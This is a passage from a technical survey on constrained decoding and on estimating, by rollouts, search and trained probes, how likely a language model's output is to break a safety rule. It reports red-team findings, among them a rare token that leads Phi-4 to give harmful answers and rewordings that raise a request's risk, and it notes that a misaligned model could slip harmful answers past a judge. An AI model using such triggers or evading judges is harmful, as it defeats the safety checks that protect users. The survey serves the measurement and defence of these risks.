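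A decoder that searches for an ending at every step, without storing one, gave the same output as accepting-path decoding on all but one or two sentences. When Zhang withheld half of the proposals, the searching decoder completed 572 of the 1,132 graphs, while accepting-path decoding completed all of them because it had a stored ending. Cutting the output back to the last prefix with a known ending and closing it there scored almost as well in the main test, but at the tighter limit it removed 567 tokens, which doesn't help if a reader has already seen them or a program has already acted on them. These results are for greedy decoding, and Zhang leaves sampling for later work.

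Zhang also discusses two related systems from 2026. ChopChop, by Nagy and colleagues, treats constrained decoding as deciding whether a prefix can still be completed into an acceptable output, and analyses which checks decide this correctly. Distance-guided decoding, by Collura and colleagues, computes in advance how many tokens it takes to reach acceptance from each state of a pushdown automaton with a bounded stack. It also keeps one known ending available, which gives context-free grammars the same guarantee within a length limit.

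### How a mask distorts the probabilities

A mask treats all permitted tokens alike, even if one is almost certain to lead to an acceptable ending and another almost certain not to. *Attention Meets Reachability* illustrates this with a rule that accepts only two strings, "a" and "ba". The model starts with "a" with probability 0.6 and with "b" with probability 0.4. After "a" it stops with probability 0.1 and otherwise writes another "a", which breaks the rule. After "b" it writes "a" with probability 0.01, and after "ba" it always stops.

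Both first tokens can lead to an accepted string, so the mask changes nothing at the first step and "b" keeps its probability of 0.4. The mask then forces the correct ending, so the decoder writes "ba" in 40% of outputs. The unmodified model produces "a" with probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and "ba" with probability 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004. "ba" therefore makes up 0.004/0.064 = 6.25% of the model's acceptable outputs, and the masked decoder writes it more than six times as often as it should.

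The paper bounds this error at a single step. Let q be the masked distribution over the next token and p* the base model's distribution given that the output ends acceptably, which is the one the Doob h-transform produces. Then

KL(q ‖ p*) ≤ log(h_max / h_min),

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and h_max and h_min are the largest and smallest survival probabilities after a permitted token. The reason is short. For a permitted token v, the ratio q(v)/p*(v) equals the average survival probability over the permitted tokens divided by h after v. The average is at most h_max and the divisor is at least h_min, so no token's log-ratio exceeds the bound, and neither does their average. If h is the same after every permitted token, the bound is zero and the mask is exact.

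In the toy case, the mask removes C and rescales A and B to 0.625 and 0.375, while the correct values are 0.172 and 0.828. The survival probabilities are 0.1 and 0.8, so their ratio is 8 and the bound is log 8 = 2.08 nats (the unit of divergence with natural logarithms). The actual divergence is

0.625 × log(0.625/0.172) + 0.375 × log(0.375/0.828) = 0.51.

For the rule that accepts "a" and "ba", the bound is log 10 = 2.30 and the actual value is 0.47. In both cases the bound is at least four times the actual value, and it covers only one token. The divergences of the individual steps add up over a whole output, so the total can be large for a long output even if no single step diverges much.

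Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) measured the error over whole outputs in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*. They used total variation distance, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outputs. Their main test rule accepts strings of balanced brackets with at most 16 brackets and three levels of nesting, 988 strings in all. With a small artificial language model, the masked distribution was 0.418 away from the correct one. Its strings averaged 5.85 brackets, compared with 2.77 under the correct distribution, because an opening bracket is usually permitted and masking doesn't account for how unlikely the model is to close it.

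With a real model, Qwen3-8B, the distance was 0.996, so the two distributions had almost no overlap. This case is extreme because the model gave all the valid strings together a probability of about one in ten million, which left hardly any of its own behaviour to preserve. The distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.68 for small JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid strings, which look much more like what people deploy.

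Nie and colleagues also show that speculative decoding, a common speed-up, does not correct the error. In this method, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them in a way that reproduces the large model's distribution exactly. If a mask has already altered that distribution, the procedure reproduces the altered version. In 33 combinations of model and rule, the sampled outputs stayed within 0.007 of the masked distribution.

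None of this breaks the rule, and for a safety rule that may be all that matters. Where the distortion matters, rejection sampling avoids it, but its failures tend to be concentrated on certain inputs. When Zhang trained his parser on only 600 graphs, 55% of single samples were invalid. If failures were independent, all eight samples would fail on about 0.8% of inputs. They actually all failed on 10.2%, so a budget of attempts based on the average failure rate would be far too small for the hard inputs.

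### Looking one token further

To correct the mask, a decoder must multiply each permitted token's probability by the survival probability after it. Nie and colleagues call this survival probability "future validity" and prove that computing it exactly for general context-free grammars is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of counting problems with no known efficient solution. A decoder can still compute it exactly if the set of valid prefixes is small enough to enumerate.

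Their cheapest approximation looks one token beyond the candidate. For a candidate v after prefix s, it adds up the probabilities of all tokens u that the rule permits after v:

estimate(v) = Σᵤ p(u | sv).

This never underestimates, because it assumes that every permitted u leads to a good ending. It requires an extra run of the model for each candidate, so a cheaper version replaces p(u | sv) with p(u | s), the probabilities that the decoder already has. On the bracket strings, the results were:

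| Estimate of the survival probability | Distance from the correct distribution |
|---|---|
| None (plain mask) | 0.418 |
| One token ahead, with probabilities already at hand | 0.359 |
| One token ahead, with an extra model run | 0.290 |
| Exact, by enumeration | 0.014 |

The remaining 0.014 is consistent with sampling error, since the exact method introduces no error of its own. The version that needs less compute removes a seventh of the error here, but on three JSON formats it increased the distance from 0.575 to 0.622, from 0.820 to 0.843 and from 0.847 to 0.878.

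The rule that accepts "a" and "ba" shows how that can happen. After "a", the rule permits only the end-of-sequence token, and after "b" only "a". At the start, the model gives the end-of-sequence token probability 0 and "a" probability 0.6. The estimates made without an extra model run reuse these probabilities, so they are 0 for "a" and 0.6 for "b". The corrected decoder then always writes "b", which it should write with probability 0.0625. The version with an extra model run gives the exact values, 0.1 for "a" and 0.01 for "b". The substitution fails because a single token often changes what the model will write next, and nearly always does in a rigid format.

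Nie and colleagues show that if every estimated survival probability is within δ of the true value, and the permitted tokens have an average survival probability m greater than δ, then the next-token distribution is at most δ/(m − δ) from the correct one. In the toy case m is 0.29/0.8 = 0.36, so an error of 0.05 in the estimates shifts the distribution by at most 0.16. For Qwen3-8B on bracket strings, m is about 10⁻⁷, so an error of 10⁻⁶ exceeds m and the bound does not apply.

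### A simpler model for the future

Another approach keeps the language model for the next token and computes the survival probability with a simpler model. A hidden Markov model has a fixed number of hidden states. At each step it moves from one to another with fixed probabilities and emits a token with a probability that depends only on the new hidden state. It writes poor text, but its future depends only on the current hidden state, while a language model's future depends on the entire prefix. If the rule is an automaton in which each token leads to a single state, the pair of hidden state i and automaton state z contains everything needed to forecast the ending. A program can compute the forecast backward:

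βₙ(i, z) = 1 if z is accepting, and 0 otherwise

βₜ(i, z) = Σⱼ P(j | i) Σᵥ P(v | j) βₜ₊₁(j, z after v).

This is the same recursion as for h, but over a manageable number of pairs instead of a vast number of prefixes. During decoding, the program averages β over the hidden states, weighting each by its probability given the text so far, and multiplies the language model's next-token probabilities by the result.

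Honghua Zhang and colleagues introduced this method as Ctrl-G in 2024, building on their 2023 work. They train the hidden Markov model on text sampled from the language model. Even if it approximates the language model poorly, the rule is still guaranteed to hold, because the estimated probability of satisfying the rule is exactly zero wherever no acceptable ending exists. A poor approximation affects only the relative probabilities of the permitted tokens.

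Ctrl-G needs a deterministic automaton, in which each state has at most one arrow per token, and some short rules require a very large one. Take the rule "the tenth token from the end is a keyword". Which token is tenth from the end isn't settled until the text ends, so a deterministic automaton has to record whether each of the last ten tokens was a keyword, which takes about 2¹⁰ states. A nondeterministic automaton may have several arrows for the same token and accepts if any path succeeds. It needs only about ten states, because at each keyword a new path can branch off that treats that keyword as the tenth token from the end. When Dang and colleagues built a nondeterministic automaton for SQL, the standard language for database queries, it had about 32,000 states, and constructing the deterministic version ran out of memory.

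When an automaton is nondeterministic, a sum over its paths counts an output three times if the output succeeds along three paths. Sun and Meel (2026), in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, solve this by sampling. Their program, NFA-LM, works backward from the end and stores samples of successful endings for each state. It assigns each ending to a single designated path so that none is counted twice. They prove that, with a chosen high probability, the estimates lie within a chosen relative error of the hidden Markov model's true probability.

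They tested it on 500 tasks that combine keywords with a rule such as "some keyword occurs an even number of times", each with an automaton of at most 50 states and a time limit of 256 seconds. Another language model rated the text from 1 to 4. For the base model Gemma-4-E2B the results were:

| Decoder | Outputs that satisfy the rule | Average quality of those outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 45.4% | 2.70 |
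| XGrammar (mask only) | 100% | 1.84 |
| Ctrl-G | 43.4% | 2.71 |
| NFA-LM | 100% | 2.48 |

Ctrl-G's failures come mostly from the larger automata, where it ran out of time or memory. The quality scores are not fully comparable, since each covers only the tasks the decoder solved, and Ctrl-G and the base model solved fewer than half. XGrammar and NFA-LM can be compared fairly, and lookahead adds more than half a point to the score. One task required a keyword on both sides of the word "and". The masked decoder wrote a sentence about an actress curling her hair, repeated "end" 46 times, and added "and uses" shortly before the length limit. NFA-LM wrote "and uses the style in the film".

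Sun and Meel could compute the exact probabilities for 232 of the tasks. The largest error relative to the hidden Markov model was 0.3%, against a permitted 10%. They state that their proof does not bound the gap between the hidden Markov model and the language model, and that gap may matter more for the quality of the text.

### Correcting the mask with many samples

Sequential Monte Carlo reaches the correct distribution without an accurate forecast, but it has to generate several outputs in parallel. Each unfinished output is called a particle. At every step, the program extends each particle by one token drawn from a proposal distribution, such as the masked one, and weights the particle to correct for the difference between the proposal and the base model. It then draws a new set of particles in proportion to their weights, which drops particles on unlikely paths and duplicates others.

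In the toy case, the mask sends about 625 of 1,000 particles to A and 375 to B. Their weights after the first token are equal, 0.5/0.625 = 0.3/0.375 = 0.8, so they don't yet correct the error. At the second token the mask forces the safe ending, which the base model would have written with probability 0.1 after A and 0.8 after B. Those probabilities become the particles' relative weights, which total 62.5 for A and 300 for B and give the correct shares of 0.172 and 0.828.

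In a long output, though, nearly all particles may have taken a bad path before the weights reflect it, and resampling cannot bring back a path that no particle took. Dang and colleagues therefore improve the proposal, using either the length-aware mask or a combination of the language model with a hidden Markov model that already takes the rule into account. Their version also accepts nondeterministic automata. It counts an output once for each successful path through the automaton, and the weights correct for the overcounting.

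On 500 questions that the model had to translate into database queries, the share of queries that returned the right result was:

| Proposal | 1 particle | 4 particles | 8 particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-length mask | 59.8% | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| Length-aware mask | 59.0% | 66.8% | 69.0% |
| With hidden Markov model | 56.2% | 67.9% | 69.1% |

Increasing the number of particles from one to eight improves the plain mask's result by 7.4 points. At eight particles, the better proposals add about two more points (roughly ten of the 500 queries), nearly all of it from respecting the length limit. The hidden Markov model helps most at four particles and hurts with one, when there are no other particles to resample from. The results for function calls were similar. With 16 particles, accuracy rose from 69.7% with the plain mask to 71.6% with a hidden Markov model of 16,384 hidden states. A model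 one sixteenth that size reached 71.5%, so the hidden Markov model evidently does not have to be very accurate.

### When a faithful forecast gets in the way

In *Meta-Ctrl*, Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a case in which accuracy can do harm. Their system has a language model write plans for household robots. One automaton checks the format token by token. Another reads whole actions, such as opening the dishwasher, and checks that each is possible at that point and that the plan reaches its goal. With both automata, the decoder can look ahead over actions, and there are only about a hundred possible actions. It also needs far fewer states than a single automaton over tokens would.

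They compared several kinds of lookahead on Llama 3 8B. "Actions" below means writing the plan step by step, and "subgoals" means listing the intermediate states to reach. VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR are two simulated households, with about 340 tasks of each type in the first and 100 in the second. The figures are the percentage of tasks that reach the goal:

| Method | VirtualHome, actions | VirtualHome, subgoals | BEHAVIOR, actions | BEHAVIOR, subgoals |
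|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 21.3 | 48.8 | 10 | 22 |
| Format mask only | 1.4 | 0.0 | 12 | 19 |
| Both automata, no language model | 83.8 | 72.5 | 31 | 52 |
| Both automata as a mask | 81.7 | 88.7 | 33 | 38 |
| Uniform lookahead | 90.7 | 88.4 | 36 | 41 |
| Trained lookahead | 90.4 | 89.9 | 34 | 36 |

The format mask shows the risk of enforcing incomplete rules. In the first column, 97.3% of its plans ran without error, but almost none achieved anything, because greedy decoding tended to produce the shortest well-formed plan.

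The last three rows use the same automata and give the same guarantee. The mask checks only whether the goal is still reachable. The uniform lookahead treats all continuations as equally likely and scores a step by how many of them succeed. It gains nine points over the mask on VirtualHome actions but none on VirtualHome subgoals, where the automaton leaves little choice.

The trained lookahead reaches fewer goals than the uniform version in three of the four columns, even though it uses a hidden Markov model fitted to the language model's own plans. Yidou-Weng and colleagues trace this to actions that a task requires but that the model almost never writes. "Sleep" and "plug in" did not occur once in about 100 million sampled tokens. An accurate forecast of the model's output therefore gives almost no probability to futures that contain them, so the decoder lowers the probability of the steps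 the rule is meant to enforce, a bias that the uniform lookahead does not have.

The differences in goals reached are small, at 0.3 points on VirtualHome actions and two and five tasks out of 100 on BEHAVIOR. The trained version's plans ran without error as often as the uniform version's on both kinds of action task, and more often on both kinds of subgoal task (93.5% to 93.2% on VirtualHome and 66% to 59% on BEHAVIOR). The missing actions are firmer evidence than these scores. Mathematically, if every acceptable plan contains the rare action, exact conditioning includes it every time, however rare it is. The penalty has an effect where the rule leaves a choice of routes, or where the forecast depends on events absent from the training sample. A safety rule can easily create that situation. If a file assistant must ask for confirmation before it deletes anything, and the base model hardly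 ever asks, a forecast trained on the base model's outputs will steer away from deletions, including those the user wants.

### Which safety rules fit

Exact lookahead works well for rules about exact strings and fixed formats. A developer can forbid a list of strings, restrict a tool-using model to certain commands and folders, or allow only read-only database queries. Listing what is permitted is safer than listing what is forbidden, because an automaton that blocks "rm -rf", a command that deletes files without asking, still allows any other spelling with the same effect.

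A finite automaton can also express rules about order, such as "confirm before deleting" or opening the dishwasher before putting a plate in, as long as a finite number of states can record what has happened. It cannot express rules that need unlimited memory, such as arithmetic on arbitrary quantities, and even a context-free grammar cannot express some structural rules. About three quarters of the invalid graphs that Zhang's best-trained parser produced on the development set first went wrong in a way that no context-free grammar can detect, such as a cycle or a reference to a concept that never appears.

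The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the rule and the information it uses. Yidou-Weng and colleagues could derive 82% of the conditions for actions from the task descriptions in VirtualHome, but only 24% in BEHAVIOR, where they had to add the benchmark's catalogue of objects and some general assumptions. Those assumptions wrongly ruled out 17% of the reference plans. On a physical robot, the automaton's starting state comes from camera data, so a plan can satisfy every condition and still fail because the system recorded a shut door as open.

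The rule "give no dangerous advice" cannot be written down in this way. No list of strings separates dangerous advice from safe advice, because the same instruction can be right for one patient and fatal for another, and it can be phrased in countless ways. A neural classifier can label the finished answer, but the label may depend on every word, so there is no small set of states from which a program could work backward. A developer can replace the rule with a narrower one, such as requiring any answer about drug doses to come from a set of approved texts. The mask can enforce that rule exactly, but it also blocks every good answer about drug doses outside the set.

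## Estimating survival by sampling continuations

If a judge can label finished outputs, a builder can estimate the survival probability even for a rule that no automaton can check. The direct method is to let the base model finish the text n times from the same prefix, have the judge label each result, and take the safe fraction. Each of these sampled continuations is a rollout. If x of the n rollouts end in a violation, the estimate is

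ĥ = (n − x) / n.

Each rollout is an independent draw from the distribution that defines h, so the average of ĥ over repeated batches equals the true h, however complicated the rule is. This holds only if the rollouts use the same temperature, top-k setting and length limit as the generation they simulate. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model repeatedly with the same prompt and found no harmful answers at temperature 0.7 and four at 1.0.

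One batch of rollouts can cover several candidate tokens. Of 100 rollouts from the start of the toy case, about 50 begin with A, 30 with B and 20 with C. A token with a probability of one in a thousand would rarely appear, so the builder has to append it to the prefix and sample from there to assess it.

### How far off the estimate can be

The number of violations x follows a binomial distribution, which gives exact limits on the true risk, 1 − h. The one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson upper limit is the risk u at which a count of x or fewer would have a probability of only 5%:

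Σₖ₌₀ˣ C(n, k) uᵏ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05.

With no violations this reduces to (1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Rollouts, all safe | 95% upper limit on the risk |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The limit is roughly 3/n, so reducing it tenfold takes ten times as many rollouts. The familiar standard error, √(ĥ(1 − ĥ)/n), is useless here because it is zero whenever every rollout is safe.

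Small batches can still separate candidates that differ a lot. Suppose 2 of 16 rollouts from A are safe and 13 of 16 from B, close to the expected numbers. The two-sided 95% intervals for survival are 2% to 38% for A and 54% to 96% for B, so the decoder can choose B with some confidence. But 16 rollouts are too few to reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 1% risk, because all 16 rollouts from a prefix with a 10% risk are safe 19% of the time.

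Comparing many candidates makes this worse. If 20 candidates all carry a 10% risk, the chance that at least one of them has a clean record after 16 rollouts is 98%, and a decoder that picks the candidate with the best record will choose such a candidate. To keep 95% confidence across all 20, each limit can have only a 0.25% chance of being wrong, which raises the upper limit for a clean record from 17% to 31%. The builder must also fix the number of rollouts in advance, because a decoder that keeps sampling until the record looks good enough will get a limit that is too low.

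### Risk at each token

The safe fraction gives no information about where in the text violations occur. For a rule under which a violation can't be undone, the builder can record the token at which each rollout first breaks it. The discrete hazard is

λₖ = P(first violation at token k | no violation before token k),

and the probability of getting through K tokens is

S(K) = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λ_K).

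A hazard of 0.1% per token leaves 0.999⁵⁰⁰ = 61% survival after 500 tokens.

The product does not assume that tokens are independent. Luo, Sandler and Fioretto (2026), in *From Positionwise Confidence to Prefix Scheduling*, use the same factorization to predict how many drafted tokens a larger model will accept, and they note that it follows from the chain rule alone. Each factor must be conditional on having survived so far. The probability of still being safe at token 20 already includes surviving the first 19, so multiplying these cumulative probabilities counts the early tokens repeatedly. With a constant hazard λ, the correct result after K tokens is (1 − λ)^K, while the mistaken product is (1 − λ)^(K(K+1)/2). At a hazard of 0.1%, the mistaken product gives 81% instead of 98% after 20 tokens, and practically zero instead of 61% after 500.

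Hazards measured early in the text predict later hazards poorly. Suppose half of all outputs have a hazard of 1% per token and the other half are harmless. The overall hazard starts at 0.5%, and if it stayed there, survival after 500 tokens would be about 8%. Survival is actually about 50%, because the risky outputs fail over time, leaving mostly harmless ones.

The rollout estimate of λₖ is the number of rollouts that first violate the rule at token k, divided by the number with no violation before k. The second count includes rollouts that have already ended safely, because a finished output can no longer break the rule. In medical statistics, a patient who leaves a trial is removed from the count because they may still fall ill later. If 50 of 100 rollouts end safely at token 10 and 25 of the other 50 violate the rule at token 20, survival is 75%. Removing the finished rollouts from the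 count would give 50%.

In the toy case, the first tokens A, B and C all have zero hazard, so the decoder can't use their own hazard to choose between them. The hazard at the second token is 0.9 after A, 0.2 after B and 1 after C.

### Searching for harmful continuations

If a batch of rollouts contains no violations, the lower limit on the risk is zero, however large the batch is. Nazeri and colleagues obtain a lower limit above zero by searching the tree of continuations for harmful ones and adding up their probabilities.

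The search needs a rough sense of direction. They take 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt from an unrestricted model, average the hidden states for each group, and subtract one average from the other. The resulting vector v points from harmless towards harmful. A partial answer y gets the score

(b / length(y) + Σₗ cos(v, rₗ(y))) × P(y | prompt),

where rₗ(y) is the hidden state after layer l and b is a constant that keeps short prefixes in play. A high score means that the model is fairly likely to write y and that its hidden states resemble those of harmful answers.

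At each step, the program takes the unexplored prefix with the highest score and extends it with each of the 10 or 20 most probable next tokens. If the judge labels an extended prefix harmful, the program adds that prefix's probability to a running total and stops exploring it. Otherwise, the program keeps the prefix in the tree. After using half of its computing budget this way, the program uses the rest to extend the most promising prefixes with their most probable next tokens.

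The total is a lower bound on the true risk. No counted prefix extends another, so the program counts no output twice, and assuming that a harmful prefix stays harmful, every output that begins with a counted prefix is a violation. A badly chosen v loosens the bound but does not invalidate it, and more computation can only tighten it. Unlike a Clopper-Pearson limit, the bound holds with certainty for the given judge and sampling settings.

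Nazeri and colleagues ran seven experiments on three models, with answers of up to 128 tokens and a total budget of 1,000 generated tokens per setting. These are the results at temperature 1.0 with the 20 most probable tokens:

| Model and request | Harmful share of samples | 95% Clopper-Pearson interval | Lower bound from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, explosive "for peaceful purposes" | 0 | 0 to 0.284 | 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
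| Llama 3.2 3B, explosive | 0 | 0 to 0.052 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Wi-Fi hacking | 0 | 0 to 0.092 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Llama 3.2 3B, bank robbery | 0 | 0 to 0.119 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Llama 3.1 8B, explosive | 0 | 0 to 0.068 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3.1 8B, bank robbery | 0.025 | 0.0006 to 0.131 | 8.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Wi-Fi hacking | 0.1 | 0.027 to 0.235 | 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

In the first five rows, sampling found no harmful answers, but the search proves that they have nonzero probability. The comparison slightly disadvantages sampling, because 1,000 tokens are enough for only about 11 answers from Phi-4 and fewer than 100 from any of the models. In the last two rows, harmful answers are common and sampling gives a far better lower limit. For the Wi-Fi request to Llama 3.1 8B, the search's bound is more than ten trillion times smaller than the lower Clopper-Pearson limit. The search's highest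 bound in any setting was 1.3 × 10⁻⁶.

These bounds are too small to help a decoder reject a token, because no practical risk threshold would be that strict. They also can't show that a prefix is safe, because that requires an upper bound on the risk, which still has to come from sampling. The search is more useful for finding failures. With Phi-4, it found the token "IAA", which is improbable but consistently among the ten most likely, and the model goes on to give harmful answers after it. This token is a real counterpart of C, or close to one.

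Most of the experiments used a short word list as the judge. Such a list satisfies the assumption that harm is permanent, but it's a crude measure of harm. For example, one flagged answer lists the explosive as an ingredient of itself. Nazeri and colleagues warn that the tree can become very large. They also warn that a single direction may capture harmfulness less well in bigger models, which would leave the bounds valid but less useful.

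### Counting whole answers

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) uses ideas from survival analysis, the statistics of how long patients live or machines run. Its survival time T is the number of complete answers a model gives to the same prompt, up to and including the first unsafe one. Because T counts answers rather than tokens, it doesn't show where in an answer the violation occurs.

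Suppose the answers are independent and each is unsafe with probability p, which equals 1 − h evaluated at the prompt. The probability that the first t answers are all safe is then (1 − p)ᵗ. This has the same form as the hazard product, with answers in place of tokens. For p = 0.001, the first 105 answers are all safe with probability about 90%.

If sampling stops after 500 answers to a prompt and all of them are safe, T is known only to be greater than 500. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Counting the prompt as perfectly safe would hide any risk it has, and dropping it would overstate the average risk across prompts.

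Davidov and colleagues want a number L for each new prompt such that T ≥ L for at least 90% of prompts. They get it in three steps:

1. They sample 500 answers to each training prompt and train a model to predict p from the prompt alone. Each predicted p implies a value for any quantile of T, such as the number of answers that T falls below 10% of the time.
2. They sample answers to a separate set of calibration prompts and estimate how often T falls below the predicted quantile, for many quantile levels.
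3. They use the highest level at which this error rate, and the rate at every lower level, is at most 10%.

This is a form of conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to correct a predictor's outputs. The bounds hold for about 90% of prompts even if the predictor is poor, though they are then less informative.

The sampling budget matters in the calibration step. To check whether T is below 200, the program may need 200 answers, and if it stops after 150 safe ones, it can't tell. So for each prompt, the program randomly either samples as many answers as the check requires or samples none. It then weights each sampled prompt by 1/π, where π was its chance of selection, so that it also represents similar prompts that were left out. Large weights make the error estimate noisy, so Davidov and colleagues choose the π values that minimize the average weight within the budget. The solution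 makes π proportional to 1/√f, capped at 1, where f is the number of answers the check requires. A prompt that needs 100 times as many answers is therefore a tenth as likely to be selected, unless the cap applies. The program has to fix these chances before sampling any answers, or the guarantee fails.

The guaranteed coverage can fall below the target by an amount that depends on the number of calibration prompts and the largest weight. The experiments used sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, about 30 million answers generated with Llama 3.2 1B, and a toxicity classifier to judge them. With 20% of the 99,442 openings set aside for calibration and weights of at most 2, the formula guarantees about 86% coverage instead of 90%, with 95% confidence. Measured coverage stayed close to 90% at every budget tested, from 10 to 1,200 answers per prompt. A simpler scheme that ignored the prompt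 when allocating answers gave invalid bounds at small budgets, and the uncorrected predictor's bounds were lower than necessary. Calibration took between four minutes and 1.8 hours on four to six GPUs. After that, computing a bound for a new prompt takes one run of the predictor and no sampling.

The 90% is an average over prompts drawn from the same source as the calibration data. Davidov and colleagues warn that it may not hold for a group of prompts selected because their bounds are high. A decoder that scored several prefixes and took the one with the highest bound would be selecting in this way, so the guarantee is better suited to deciding which prompts need stronger checks than to choosing tokens.

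### When violations are very rare

If the risk of a violation is μ, it takes 1/μ rollouts on average to see one, and about 100/μ to estimate μ with a standard error of 10% of its value. For a risk of one in a million, the estimate takes about 100 million rollouts. The developer of a service that gives millions of answers a day needs this precision, but a decoder choosing between tokens seldom does, since it can accept any candidate whose risk is clearly below its threshold.

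Importance sampling estimates the probability of a rare violation by sampling from a modified model q that breaks the rule more often than the base model p. Each violation y then counts as p(y)/q(y) instead of 1, so one that q writes 500 times as often as p counts as 1/500. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) built q by adding a "harmful" direction to the model's hidden states. With 10 to 20 times fewer samples, they matched the estimates from direct sampling, including for risks around 10⁻⁴. The comparison is rough at that level, because the direct estimates used 10,000 samples per request, in which a violation with a probability of 10⁻⁴ appears about once.

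Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, went further by training the weights of q. They tested the method on events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as rare as 10⁻⁹. Even including training, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for one family of events, the presence of particular tokens, at probabilities below 10⁻⁷. Typical errors were still large. With 128 samples per estimate from GPT-2, 95% of estimates for events that rare fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

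A different approach keeps the base model and concentrates rollouts where they are most informative. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, pause a batch of unfinished texts at intervals and group them by their hidden states or their harm scores so far. They then copy texts in thinly populated groups and discard some in crowded ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total stays the same. The estimate is unbiased for any grouping, but its accuracy depends heavily on which grouping they use. For a toxic story with a probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, the best grouping was as accurate as direct sampling with 2.2 times as many samples. Grouping by the harm score alone was only as accurate as direct sampling with 0.38 times as many, because the score early in a story says little about how it will end.

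Each of these estimates applies to one exact prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to defeat any safeguards. For one request to Phi-4, the most harmful of 25 rewordings raised the estimated risk from about one in a million to 19%. A decoder therefore can't assume that an estimate for one prefix holds for a similar one. Sampling again for every candidate at every step takes a lot of compute, which is a reason to train a predictor on labelled rollouts instead.

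### When the judge is wrong

More rollouts reduce sampling error but leave the judge's errors untouched. If the true risk is r, and the judge catches a share c of violations and wrongly flags a share f of safe outputs, the measured risk approaches

c × r + f × (1 − r).

Suppose c is 90%, f is 1% and the true risk r is 0.1%. The measured risk is then 1.09%, eleven times too high, and 92% of the flagged outputs are false alarms. A Clopper-Pearson interval from a million rollouts would be very narrow but not contain the true value. A builder who knew f exactly could solve the equation for r. But if the builder knows only that f is between 0.9% and 1.1%, the corrected risk could be anything from zero to 0.2%.

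False alarms matter most when the question is whether a violation ever occurs. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them under greedy decoding, but with 10,000 samples per request, 74% got at least one harmful answer. Even if no answer were harmful, a judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would produce a hit for 63% of requests. The judge is probably better than that, because the same test found hits for only 17.9% of requests with Olmo 3 7B. If false alarms were equally likely for every request, their rate on Olmo's answers could be at most about two in 100,000. Angell and colleagues list judge errors as a limitation, and add that a capable misaligned model could write harmful answers that a judge misses.

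A missed violation makes a prefix look safer than it is. If the judge misses a tenth of violations at random, the measured risk is a tenth too low, which rarely changes the choice of token. But if it misses all violations of one kind, such as threats in a language it handles badly, the estimated survival probability for some prefixes can be 100% when the true probability is near zero.

When a builder replaces or corrects the judge, stored rollouts from the base model remain usable because only the labels change, but samples from a model modified to produce one kind of harm may not. Liu and colleagues tested this by lowering the score at which a story counts as toxic, which raised the true probability of a toxic story from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. Re-scoring their stored texts gave estimates within 15% of the new value, while two methods whose sampling targeted the old definition gave estimates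 about 60% too low.

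## Training a model to predict survival

With 20 candidates and 16 rollouts each, a decoder would generate 320 continuations to write one token. A developer can instead do the sampling in advance, train a model to predict from a prefix how the output will end, and use that model in place of rollouts during decoding. Here g(s) is the model's prediction of the survival probability h(s). Unlike an estimate from rollouts, g(s) may be biased for a given prefix, because the model generalizes from other prefixes.

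Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, trained small predictors to judge from partial text whether the finished text would have a required attribute. In one test, GPT-2 Medium had to complete rhyming couplets in iambic pentameter. Yang and Klein sampled 10 million texts from the model, cut off the endings, and trained predictors for metre, rhyme and sentence ending on what remained. When they used the predictions to adjust the next-token probabilities, 44% of the new lines met all three requirements, compared with none for the unmodified model and 21% for a fine-tuned one. In a line that had to rhyme with "fear", the decoder wrote the two-syllable word "pretty" when three syllables were left, so that "clear" could be the tenth syllable.

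### What the predictor reads

The predictor's input can be the text, the base model's hidden state, or its next-token probabilities. A predictor that takes text works with any base model but has to process the text itself. The base model already computes the hidden state during generation, so a small network on top of it is enough. The value head in Einbinder and colleagues' filter has three layers. The probe in Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) combines hidden states from three layers of the base model in a small attention block. But every base model needs its own probe, and Ant Group trained versions for 29 of them.

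Some attributes are harder to predict from hidden states than others. Yang and Klein found that predictors using GPT-2 Medium's top hidden layer were very poor at predicting metre and rhyme. For safety, the last layer seems to contain most of the information a probe can use. SingProbe scored an unsafe response above a safe one in 96.5% of random pairs when it used only that layer, compared with 96.8% when it used three layers.

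*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses next-token probabilities as input to its predictor. At each step, it takes the 50 most probable tokens and averages the predictor's embeddings of them, weighted by probability. The predictor receives the prompt and one of these averages per step, and it works with any base model that exposes its probabilities.

The blend does not show which token the model drew. After one token in the toy case, the input is the same mixture of A, B and C whichever one was drawn, although their survival probabilities are 0.1, 0.8 and 0. The difference first appears in the next blend, because the next distribution depends on the token drawn. The blend is therefore less suited to choosing between candidate tokens than to stopping a bad answer early, which is what Huang and colleagues built it for.

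### Which prefixes to train on

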